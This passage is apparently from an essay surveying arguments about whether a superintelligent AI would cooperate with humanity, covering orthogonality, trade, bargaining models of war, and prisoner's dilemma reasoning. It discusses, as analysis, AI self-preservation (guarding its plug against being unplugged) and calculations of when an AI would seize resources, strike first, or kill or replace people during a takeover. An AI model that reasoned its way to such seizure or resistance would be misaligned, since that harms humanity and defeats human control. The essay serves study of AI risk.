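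Suppose the pi agent wants to borrow computing time on the same terms. It can follow Kant's reasoning and agree that the trick depends on other people's honesty. Hume would treat this as just a useful fact about the trick, while Kant would treat it as a reason not to play it, because the agent can't consistently want everyone to act as it does. But this inconsistency doesn't hinder the pi agent's goal, unlike the circular preferences that Omohundro expects AI systems to remove. The agent gains digits by making an exception of itself, so its goal gives it no reason to stop.

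Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to derive morality from what any agent must accept. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong mentions that AI researchers have taken up Gewirth's argument. Gewirth begins with the fact that every agent acts for some purpose and needs freedom and a basic level of well-being to achieve it. He infers that the agent must claim a right to both. Since it can base this claim only on being an agent with purposes, it must grant the same right to every other agent.

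Like Bostrom's case for convergent means, the argument begins with things that nearly any agent needs, so it doesn't assume a human goal. The doubtful step is from needing freedom to claiming a right to it. The pi agent needs people not to unplug it, but it can meet that need by guarding the plug, without thinking that people would wrong it by unplugging it.

The goal-independence test assumes, as Hume did, that reason alone does not set an agent's goals. In the expected utility formula, evidence changes the probabilities, but nothing changes the utility function. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote another philosopher's remark that the formal theory would equally allow an agent to revise its utilities and leave its probabilities alone. So the modeler chooses to hold the goal fixed, and a Kantian will object that this is the wrong way to model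 a rational agent.

### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon find a related problem in the standard argument for AI risk. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could occur with almost any final goal. They accept both premises but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. A machine would need general intelligence, the flexible sort that people have, to escape control. The orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

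They then apply each meaning to both claims. If "intelligence" always means general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, since people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could begin to wonder whether it was worthwhile. If it always means instrumental intelligence, the claim that a superintelligence would escape control looks doubtful. Programs already play Go far better than any human, but they have no information about anything beyond the board and are no threat to anyone.

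Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous because it can think about things outside the game, such as its power supply. Müller and Cannon illustrate this ability by comparing a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that a battle isn't worth winning. They ask why a machine that can consider its power supply wouldn't also consider whether chess matters.

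Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. Defenders of the standard argument expect it to see the advantages of staying switched on and even of killing all humans, but not to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit on its thinking arbitrary.

Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent, for example, is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program can consider whether some things are more important than Go, but the answer depends on what "important" means. If it means important to the program, nothing is more important than Go, because the program's only goal is to win. If it means something that doesn't depend on the program's goal, such as reducing suffering, the program can conclude that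 other things are more important and still keep playing to win.

Dung makes a similar point. The orthogonality thesis is about goals and is compatible with intelligence improving moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and have no motive to act on their conclusions. It could also reconsider its goal and have no motive to change it, because it would judge any new goal by the one it already had.

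People seem to revise their final goals, though, so Dung has to explain why a superintelligence wouldn't. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. Hunger strikers make this less convincing, because they at least overrule the drive for food for something they judge more important. Dung also suggests that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect.

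If Hume's account is right, these replies show that an agent could think about anything and still care about only one thing, but they don't show that the account is right. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximizer, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind, which the Moral Realism Tall Order would rule out.

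### An effective agent that morality doesn't move

Bostrom tries to defend orthogonality without relying on Hume. He argues that even if some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. A very intelligent agent might also never form those beliefs, or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

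Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any fuller sense. His example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an imaginary man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner, able to compare surgeons and negotiate the fee for a Tuesday operation without anaesthetic. Similarly, even if moral truths exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack a faculty needed to understand them fully and still be extremely good at getting what it wants.

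Dung reaches a similar conclusion by looking at what internalists claim. Their critics point to amoralists, people who understand moral theory well and can give others sound ethical advice but feel no pull to follow it themselves. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strict internalists don't usually deny that such people exist, but they say that these people use moral words without fully meaning them and don't sincerely judge that they ought to do something. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strict internalism would imply only that the announcement wasn't a genuine moral judgement. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only agents that are, for instance, psychologically normal, and the pi agent may not qualify.

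If knowing a moral truth includes being motivated to act on it, skill at prediction and planning doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence will know any moral truths. If knowing one only means having the right answer, a superintelligence may know them all without acting on them. A realist who wants to combine the three premises therefore needs a reason why the same skill should bring both the answer and the motive.

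Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to ethical considerations may depend on each other as a mind develops, so that an AI system could hardly lose one without damage to the other. As evidence, Railton points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. This dependence would make moral superintelligence likely but not necessary. But the evidence comes from human minds, which develop in a particular way and begin with human emotions.

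Armstrong allows exceptions to orthogonality similar to Bostrom's. He argues that to deny it for any other goal, a critic must believe that no effective algorithm with that goal could exist, that a society with a million years and huge resources couldn't build one, and that evolution couldn't produce one. And if all superintelligences ended up with the same few goals, this would have to happen even when their designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it.

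His most direct argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects it to a much simpler system whose goal is to produce as many digits of pi as possible. The simple system uses the oracle to predict how many digits each plan would yield, then chooses the plan with the most. It would choose a plan that yields 15 billion digits and kills everyone over one that yields 10 billion and harms no one. The oracle's output may include the judgment that this plan is wrong, but the simple system uses only the number of digits. Together they are far better than any human at choosing effective means to an end. The combination would still kill people even though a Kantian might not call it a rational agent.

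The oracle might refuse to help if moral knowledge motivated it. To rely on this objection, critics of orthogonality must claim that only a system that cares how people use its predictions can predict well enough. Weather models work as well for smugglers as for lifeboat crews, although forecasting the weather takes far less understanding than forecasting all of a plan's effects.

These arguments make it hard to believe that such an agent is impossible, even if moral realism is true. They provide much less evidence about how likely one is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes Armstrong for arguing only against the very strong claim that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a few goals. Someone could instead believe that intelligence makes good goals more likely.

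The evidence from humans is mixed. Armstrong lists great scientists whose characters ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, while Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few leading scientists of the last century supported the Nazis. Both observations are weak evidence about a mind that starts without sympathy, because most people have some.

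### Selection for intelligence itself

Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's final goal moving through the space of possible goals as the agent reflects, until it settles. It could settle on almost any goal if orthogonality is right, but only on the goal that morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There could also be a few goals on which it might settle, in which case designers would need to give the agent an initial goal near a good one.

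*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a LessWrong essay that draws on the philosopher Nick Land, proposes that goals would mainly settle on intelligence itself. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist among all possible minds, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would probably not produce one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it separates intelligence from values.

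The essay argues that an agent devoted to making paperclips is at a disadvantage. As an agent learns, its concepts change. "Paperclip" is an everyday idea, and an agent that has come to think in terms of fundamental physics must keep working out what the word refers to. It must also reject any change to itself that would make it more capable but weaken its attachment to paperclips. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake avoids both problems and should eventually outcompete the paperclip maker. The essay cites human history as weak support, since an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the radiation left over from the early universe.

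One reply is that the paperclip agent can improve its intelligence as a means and switch to making paperclips once it has beaten its rivals. How much its burdens matter depends on how large they are and how long the competition lasts. Suppose a rival gains 1 per cent on it every round. After ten rounds the rival is about 10 per cent ahead, but after 1,000 it is some 21,000 times as large. If one agent wins outright in the early rounds, a burden of this size will seldom determine the winner.

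The essay treats an early victory as the central issue and answers that a winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate new threats. But difficult tasks are not competitors, and the paperclip agent could use all the intelligence they required and still want paperclips. A commenter also questions whether selection favours intelligence at all, since huge numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might defeat a few clever ones.

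The author says that even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be friendly, and that it might not care at all whether humans survive. An agent that wanted more intelligence for its own sake would have the same reasons as the pi agent to build computers out of whatever was available. The argument therefore casts doubt on the paperclip example but gives people little reason to feel safer.

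### What each side must show

According to Dung, a critic of orthogonality needs to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals. It isn't enough to show that a superintelligence could think about ethics, or that ignoring ethics would be irrational in Kant's sense. When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* online, he said it would succeed if it made people argue for, rather than assume, the view that a clever enough AI would discover the right morality. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, had already concluded that an AI was unlikely to come to value human welfare for its own sake unless people designed it with that in mind.

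A realist who wants to reassure people must also show that acting on the moral truth would be good for humans. According to *Against Coercion*, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values whether or not its designers liked them. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which pleasure is the only good. The best use of matter would then be to arrange it to produce as much pleasure per kilogram as possible. Human brains fall far short of that, so a perfectly moral superintelligence would replace us. Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for humans and converting the rest of the accessible universe, but people could insist on this only if they could still choose the machine's values. Müller and Cannon themselves see some merit in the view that human extinction would be the best outcome.

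To predict what a superintelligence will do, defenders of the test need to show that agents whose goals stay fixed are reasonably likely, and can't just assume it. Armstrong's oracle is a design for such an agent, but the design alone doesn't show that such agents are likely. Häggström is sceptical of the Moral Realism Tall Order but gives it a probability above zero, and concludes that it reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, assuming that reasoning would never improve an AI's goals. If they then allow a 20 per cent chance that reasoning would lead it to goals that protect people, their estimate falls to 8 per cent.

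## The claim that it would cooperate because trade and peace pay

An AI could treat people well without having good goals. A shopkeeper needn't love her customers to serve them, and countries that dislike each other are usually at peace. Some writers therefore expect a superintelligence to cooperate with people out of self-interest, because it would gain by trading with them and lose by fighting them. This argument doesn't depend on the AI being kind, so it is more likely to hold across different goals than the claims that a superintelligence would do what people mean or discover what is right.

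### Chips and theorems

The case for trade relies on comparative advantage, a principle economists trace to David Ricardo. It implies that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI can use one unit of energy to either make 100 computer chips or prove 100 theorems. Humans also have one unit, with which they can either make 1 chip or prove 2 theorems. The AI gives up one chip for each theorem it proves, but the humans give up only half a chip. If the humans prove 2 theorems and trade them to the AI for 1.5 chips, they end up with 1.5 chips instead of 1. The AI gives 1.5 chips for theorems that it would have given up 2 chips to prove itself, so each side gains half a chip.

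The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a similar example in *AI rights for human safety*. Their AI wants only to find prime numbers and is better than people at every task, but it never has as many processors as it could use. It can't use a processor to find primes while that processor is steering a robot, so it can gain by hiring people to do other work.

These calculations compare trading with leaving each other alone. As a participant in the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI* points out, the theorem doesn't rule out one side doing better by killing the other and taking what it has. If the AI seized the humans' unit of energy, it could make another 100 chips. Trade brings it only half a chip, so trade is the better choice only if seizing the energy would use up more than 99.5 chips' worth of resources. Haggling barely changes this. The AI can never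 gain more than 1 chip from the deal, because the humans wouldn't sell 2 theorems for less than the 1 chip they could make themselves.

The comparison is the same for nearly any goal that keeps using resources. The pi agent and the paperclip agent would both rather have 100 chips than half a chip. The exceptions are agents with little use for more, such as the one that wants a logo on the moon. It may already have all the chips it needs, and a war could endanger the launch. For the others, the choice between trade and seizure depends on how well the AI could manage without people and how much it would lose by seizing resources, which depends on relative power.

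As the AI becomes more capable, seizing the humans' resources becomes more attractive, but trading with them does not. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at everything, making a theorem still means giving up one chip, so it still gains half a chip by trading 1.5 chips for 2 theorems. But if it seized the humans' unit of energy, it could now use it to make 1,000 chips.

Armstrong does a similar calculation in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the person trades one video for two of the AI's hamburgers, but the AI could make 500 videos with the energy the person spends on one. Armstrong says that if the person could make 100 videos a day and the universe lasted only one day, the AI would try to seize the person's energy even with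 a one in 50,000 chance of success.

That figure assumes the AI would lose almost nothing if an attempt failed. The day's trade would save the AI 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a successful seizure would bring it 50,000 videos. If any attempt ended the trade, the AI would need at least a one in 1,000 chance of success, and a higher chance if the person could retaliate. Armstrong agrees that the AI would hold back if it expected to lose more than it gained by trying. He also explains that countries rarely face such a temptation because hardly any country is better than another at everything, much of a country's wealth is in its people and infrastructure, and wars damage the winner too.

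### What a war would cost

Barnett thinks rational parties that can communicate and negotiate would usually keep the peace, because war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade. He made this case in the comments on Leong's 2024 post *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which introduces a paper by Dung. He adds that this has little to do with shared values, since economists often treat strangers as if they cared nothing for each other's interests, and their models still seldom predict war as the normal state of affairs.

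Barnett asks people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, who become far more powerful than everyone else. He finds that most people expect them to trade and compromise with ordinary humans. People who fear AI explain this by saying such beings would share human values, but he thinks the costs of war explain it better. He considers it more or less the default that humans will end up with less than 1 per cent of the world's income but a high standard of living.

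He also observes that one could pick out a group of people who hold more than 99 per cent of the world's wealth and could take over if they united. He says they don't largely because they aren't coordinated, and that AI systems might not be either. This gives no reassurance about a single superintelligence, which wouldn't have to persuade anyone to join it. Dung replies that a unified agent with enough power and no concern for people would plausibly try to take control, but that it is much harder to predict what AI systems would do if they are divided or care about people to some extent.

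The political scientist James Fearon's bargaining model of war makes the argument about war's losses more exact. Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* Two sides want shares of a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner takes the rest. If one side wins with probability p, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to that side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. These add up to only 1 − d, so both sides would always prefer some division of the undamaged pot to war.

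With an even chance of victory and a war that destroys a fifth of the pot, fighting is worth 40 per cent of the pot to each side. Both would accept any deal that gives each of them between 40 and 60 per cent. The range moves as the AI gets stronger and can win with less destruction:

| AI's chance of winning | Share of the pot destroyed | Share humans could keep in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
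| 90% | 10% | 9% to 19% |
| 99% | 1% | about 1% to 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | about 0.01% to 0.02% |

The conclusion that some deal is better than war holds for nearly any goal, as long as each side wants more of the pot. But the model sets no minimum for what the weaker side gets. For this reason, Goldstein confines his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on anthills, because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power widens.

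A tiny share could still be plenty if the economy grew enough. In an economy 10,000 times the size of today's, 0.01 per cent would equal everything the world produces now. Barnett's picture of people who are rich on a small fraction of world income is therefore consistent with the model. But 0.01 per cent would be far too little before that growth, so the picture also requires the AI to leave people enough to live on in the meantime.

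### A ruler that needs taxpayers

A stronger party can have reasons to hold back besides the damage a war would do. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) argues that the right incentives can restrain even a far stronger party, while acknowledging that the strong have preyed on the weak throughout history. Thompson assumes a superintelligence that gives human welfare zero weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc that humans own, which it can either buy or steal. Thompson examines four situations, each worse for people than the last.

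In the first case, a government is still strong enough to punish the AI. The AI trades for zinc instead of stealing it if it believes the threat of punishment. That threat is credible only if punishing theft would leave people better off than tolerating it. In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, and people can move their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI is patient enough, it takes only part of the zinc to keep people from leaving.

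In the third situation, people can't leave. Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country gains from its subjects' prosperity. If the AI takes all the zinc, people have little reason to produce more, so it may do better to tax them. Let S be what it gets by taking everything at once, s what it can get in each later period after doing so, and T what it collects each period in tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period compared with this one. It prefers taxation when

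δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose a superintelligence can either take 100 tonnes now and 10 in each later year, or tax people 40 tonnes every year. It will tax them if its yearly discount factor, δ, is at least 60/90, or two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

In the last situation, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no interest in people's future output. Thompson borrows an answer from research on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough zinc for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay for zinc before people produce it. It will if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and has no better use for its resources. Otherwise it ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

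Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. But outcomes that count as avoiding catastrophe can still be grim. Thompson writes that an AI that owned people as slaves might give them food, healthcare and education if this maximized what it could extract from them over time.

The AI's final goal matters little here, because agents that want digits, diamonds or a logo on the moon could all need zinc. The conclusion does depend on the AI's circumstances, because it assumes that the supply of zinc will last only if people keep producing it. In the third situation, the AI can trade, tax or steal, but it can't take over the mines and run them with its own machines.

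With that option, a patient enough AI would have reason to replace people because of the long future that Thompson counts on to restrain it. Suppose the AI could spend the equivalent of 60 tonnes on machines that produce 50 tonnes every year, including the first, which is 10 tonnes a year more than it would collect in tax. The extra 10 tonnes a year are worth more than the initial 60 if δ is above five sixths. With these figures, an AI steals if δ is below two thirds, taxes people if it is between two thirds and five sixths, and replaces them if it is higher.

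Thompson gives a reason why the AI might not want to replace people. Even if it could make zinc better than they can, its processing power might be more valuable for designing spacecraft or tiny machines. This is the same argument as the prime-number example, and it works if the AI is mainly short of processors. But people also use land and energy. If those are scarcer, whether the AI benefits from keeping people depends on whether a person produces more with that land and energy than a machine would.

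### Why the horses disappeared

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky uses horses to explain the limits of Ricardo's theorem. The theorem implies that horses must still have had a comparative advantage in something after engines took over much of their work, but their population collapsed. He says the arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, whereas in reality a worker may produce less than it costs to keep them alive.

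The example of chips and theorems shows how this can happen. The humans in it own their unit of energy, so they can use all of it on theorems. If they had to buy energy, they would be competing with an AI that could make 100 chips from each unit and would therefore pay almost 100 chips for it. At that price, the 1.5 chips the humans earn would buy only about 1.5 per cent of a unit. They would still have a comparative advantage in theorems, but they couldn't afford the energy to use it. Horses were in a similar position because they didn't own any pasture.

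Yudkowsky makes the same point about sunlight. To pay a superintelligence to let sunlight reach Earth, people would have to use that light to produce goods worth more to the superintelligence than anything it could make with the same light. He thinks it would be odd if they could. He also mentions that when Europeans took over the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to them than the land. In the discussion of *Comparative advantage and AI*, one participant says it is wildly mistaken to think that colonists and Native Americans hardly traded. The correction is fair, but trade didn't stop colonists from taking the land.

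The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives the best answer to the comparison with horses. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he argues that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, so people can specialize and trade with them. An engine does much the same job as a horse, but people might provide something that AI systems can't easily copy. He expects growing incomes to raise demand for what people produce, but accepts that comparative advantage guarantees them work, not a living wage. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise concludes that people would need some other protection. According to Tabarrok's follow-up, *What about the horses*, Barnett also thinks human labour might be worth less than subsistence.

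Whether people remain hard to replace depends partly on who the customers are. Human customers may pay extra for a human nurse or musician. The pi agent has no such preference, so it would hire a person only if the person could do the job with fewer resources than a machine it could build. Such jobs are likely to become rarer as it improves its machines. An AI that prefers human work for its own sake would keep hiring people, but an argument that relies on this preference assumes something about the AI's goal.

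If wages won't support people, they could live on what they own, including land, energy and shares in companies run by AI systems. That protects them only if the AI systems respect their property.

### Deals that both sides can trust

Even when peace is better for both sides, they may fail to agree on it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI for many years, made this point in reply to Barnett. He says economists are still confused about what causes wars. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, but people give themselves a 50 per cent chance. If the war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, the AI won't accept less than 79 per cent of them, and people won't accept less than 40 per cent. The demands add up to 119 per cent, so the two sides can't make a deal.

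Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common, because there have been no wars between humans and AI systems to learn from, AI abilities are hard to measure, and both sides have reasons to bluff. Barnett accepts that human irrationality could lead to war with AI, but answers that people are already irrational and most of them don't live in war zones. He doubts that making one side more rational would make war more likely. A superintelligence could reduce the disagreement by showing what it can do, unless that would give people a way to defend themselves.

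An agreement also has to last. In the discussion of Dung's paper, Wei Dai asks how people could know that an AI that makes peace today won't take everything once it is stronger. Goldstein calls this the problem of power shifts. If the AI's chance of victory is 50 per cent this year and will be 99 per cent next year, people can expect any deal made now to give way to a much worse one. They may want to attack while they still have a chance, and the AI, expecting this, may strike first.

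Some agreements would change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an off switch, which would make the AI weaker, and a right to improve itself, which would make it stronger. Compromise on either is hard because whichever side gains power can use it to demand more. These problems arise from what each side can do and know, so they would affect an AI with almost any goal that conflicts with human goals.

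Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose making cooperation worthwhile by giving AI systems some basic legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then build up wealth through many small transactions with people, and each side would lose future business by attacking the other. The proposal could help while courts can still enforce judgments against both sides. It offers less protection against a superintelligence that can ignore the courts or no longer gains anything from trading with people.

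Other AI systems might then enforce the rules. Barnett argues that taking over the world becomes harder as technology advances, because a very intelligent agent would face others like it, just as someone with a gun isn't especially powerful when everybody has one. Many of those agents might have a stake in preventing a takeover.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting people's, just as farmers take eggs from their own hens without being called thieves. AI systems might also be able to inspect one another's minds to check that a promise is honest, which people couldn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans who legally own most of a world full of superintelligences to mice who legally own a city, and say they can't predict when or how the city's human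 residents would take control but don't expect the mice to keep it.

Barnett's side can answer that an AI expecting newer systems to overtake it has a reason to support a rule protecting whoever falls behind. Humans would benefit if the rule covered everyone, but the systems could limit it to those able to verify each other's promises. This answer is therefore strongest if AI systems become powerful gradually, within an economy where many of their contracts and possessions already depend on human law.

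Soares also thinks that people would be dangerous to a superintelligence even if their weapons posed no threat. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and the second could be a serious rival. An agent with almost any long-term goal would want to prevent that, so this argument passes the test. But the AI could prevent it without killing people, by confiscating their advanced computers and posting machines to watch them. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who has debated the question with Soares, estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make humans extremely unlikely to cause serious trouble.

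This is a good answer if the AI has some reason to keep people alive. If it has none, it will guard them or kill them depending on which takes fewer resources, even if both take very few.

### A little sunlight

Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because Earth is such a small part of the solar system. Yudkowsky calculates that if a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the light that reaches Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would pay only if he had a reason to want what the $77 would buy.

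The claim that sparing Earth would take few resources doesn't assume a human value, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would spare it. The paperclip agent wouldn't leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, because doing so would mean slightly fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, and far more sunlight than that falls on Earth.

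One objection is that a superintelligence might be content with a small amount of energy. Yudkowsky answers that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would regard it as a failure and build another. Even a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an energetic one to serve it. The first answer concerns companies' incentives, and the second concerns which means would be useful to an agent with a modest goal. Both are reasons to expect that at least one AI would want all the sunlight, but they don't show that every AI would.

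A more serious reply to Yudkowsky is that the AI does need a motive, but a very weak one would be enough. The LessWrong post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice* attributes this view to Christiano, who finds it fairly plausible that AI systems will be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals. Most people would give up a trillionth of their income to prevent many harms they seldom think about.

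Ryan Greenblatt develops the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that if AI systems had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems would eventually control.

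An AI would need very little motive to save humanity. For example, its utility could be the fraction of available resources it uses for its main goal, plus w if humanity survives. If saving humanity takes a billionth of the resources, the AI will do it whenever w is more than a billionth. The paperclip agent has a w of exactly zero, so it won't. An agent with a slightly negative w would give up resources to get rid of people.

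The argument therefore assumes that the AI values human survival, if only very slightly. Drawing its goals at random doesn't ensure this. If the draw treats human survival and extinction alike, w is as likely to be negative as positive. The odds are worse if the AI cares about exactly what Earth's matter is used for, since people are only one of countless possible uses. Yudkowsky says that even if Arnault spent his fortune on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after fewer than three billion purchases and would probably never buy any particular thing.

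Christiano and Greenblatt, who don't rely on a random draw, think AI systems might come to care about people because of how people made them, or might spare humanity because other beings who cared about it offered them something in return. Greenblatt includes aliens among those beings. In such an exchange the AI needn't care about people, but someone else must, so the argument still assumes that someone values them. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that AI systems that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70 per cent chance that they would have such a motive and it would be strong enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion.

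A reader who shares many of his intuitions commented that the chance of the AI caring even a little was at most 10 to 15 per cent. The reader thought an AI that picked up a distorted concern for people would probably satisfy it with crude simulations of humans who praised its work. The disagreement is mostly about what goals training would give an AI, which arithmetic about the size of the solar system can't settle.

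Greenblatt also describes cases in which a weak motive wouldn't be enough. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay a large loss. An AI racing against others might lose a large share of the resources by slowing down, even if the AIs collectively would lose almost nothing from the delay. And an AI might fail to act on such a minor priority, as people and organizations often do.

A weak motive would also do little to protect people while an AI was still taking power. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of success by one percentage point, and that success would bring it all the available resources and failure none. By sparing those people, it would give up an expected one per cent of those resources, ten million times what it would give up by sparing them after it had won. Greenblatt's overall estimate is that if misaligned AI systems do take over, about half of the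 people alive would die and the chance of extinction would be about 25 per cent.

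## The claim that it would cooperate because rational agents can rely on each other

Two parties may both gain from keeping an agreement, but each may gain more by breaking it while the other keeps it. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of this problem. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter (1983) credits its discovery to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation in 1950.

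Suppose an AI and humanity have agreed to leave each other's computers alone. Each side can cooperate by keeping the agreement or defect by breaking it, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are in units of whatever each side wants.

| | Humans cooperate | Humans defect |
|---|---|---|
| AI cooperates | 3 each | AI 0, humans 5 |
| AI defects | AI 5, humans 0 | 1 each |

If humans cooperate, the AI gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If humans defect, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for the AI either way, and for humans too. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. There are three well-known ways to avoid this result, and none requires the players to like each other.

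### Playing again and again

The first is to repeat the game. Suppose humans cooperate until the AI defects, and then defect for ever. The AI discounts later rounds by a factor δ, as in Thompson's model. If it always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round. If it defects at once, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one:

value of cooperating = 3 / (1 − δ)

value of defecting = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

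Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if δ is 1/2 or more. When δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. This makes cooperation stable but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect from the start also have no reason to change.

The calculation assumes that humans will still be there to punish the AI. If its first defection removes them and it keeps the payoff of 5 forever, defecting is worth 5 / (1 − δ), which is more than the 3 / (1 − δ) from cooperating, however patient the AI is.

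Between these cases, defection might remove humans with probability q and otherwise bring permanent punishment. The AI then does at least as well by cooperating only if

δ(1 − q) ≥ 1/2

An AI with a δ of 0.9 will defect if its chance of removing humans is above about 44 per cent. Even an almost perfectly patient AI will defect if the chance is above 50 per cent. Greater intelligence may make an AI more patient, but it also makes an attempt to remove humans more likely to succeed.

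### Twenty letters

The second argument for cooperating applies even if the players meet only once. In a June 1983 column, reprinted with two others on the subject in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), Hofstadter describes sending twenty friends a letter inviting them to play this game for real money. Each friend chose once, and that choice applied to their games with all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, each would get $19.

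Hofstadter hoped the players would all cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, all good reasoners will make the same one, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Then either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and each player does better if everyone cooperates. He called players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do so. Demski notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, although how it applies to symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, is clear enough.

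Fourteen of the friends defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown the strength of cooperative strategies in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Another friend, Sidney Nagel, lost sleep over the letter but couldn't justify cooperating. His choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he treated the others' choices as fixed and defected, which would earn him more.

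Nagel's reasoning fits causal decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose the act with the best range of outcomes while holding fixed whatever it can't control (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*). Evidential decision theory doesn't have that restriction, so an agent may treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose.

Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability m. An evidential reasoner calculates

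value of cooperating = 3m

value of defecting = m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

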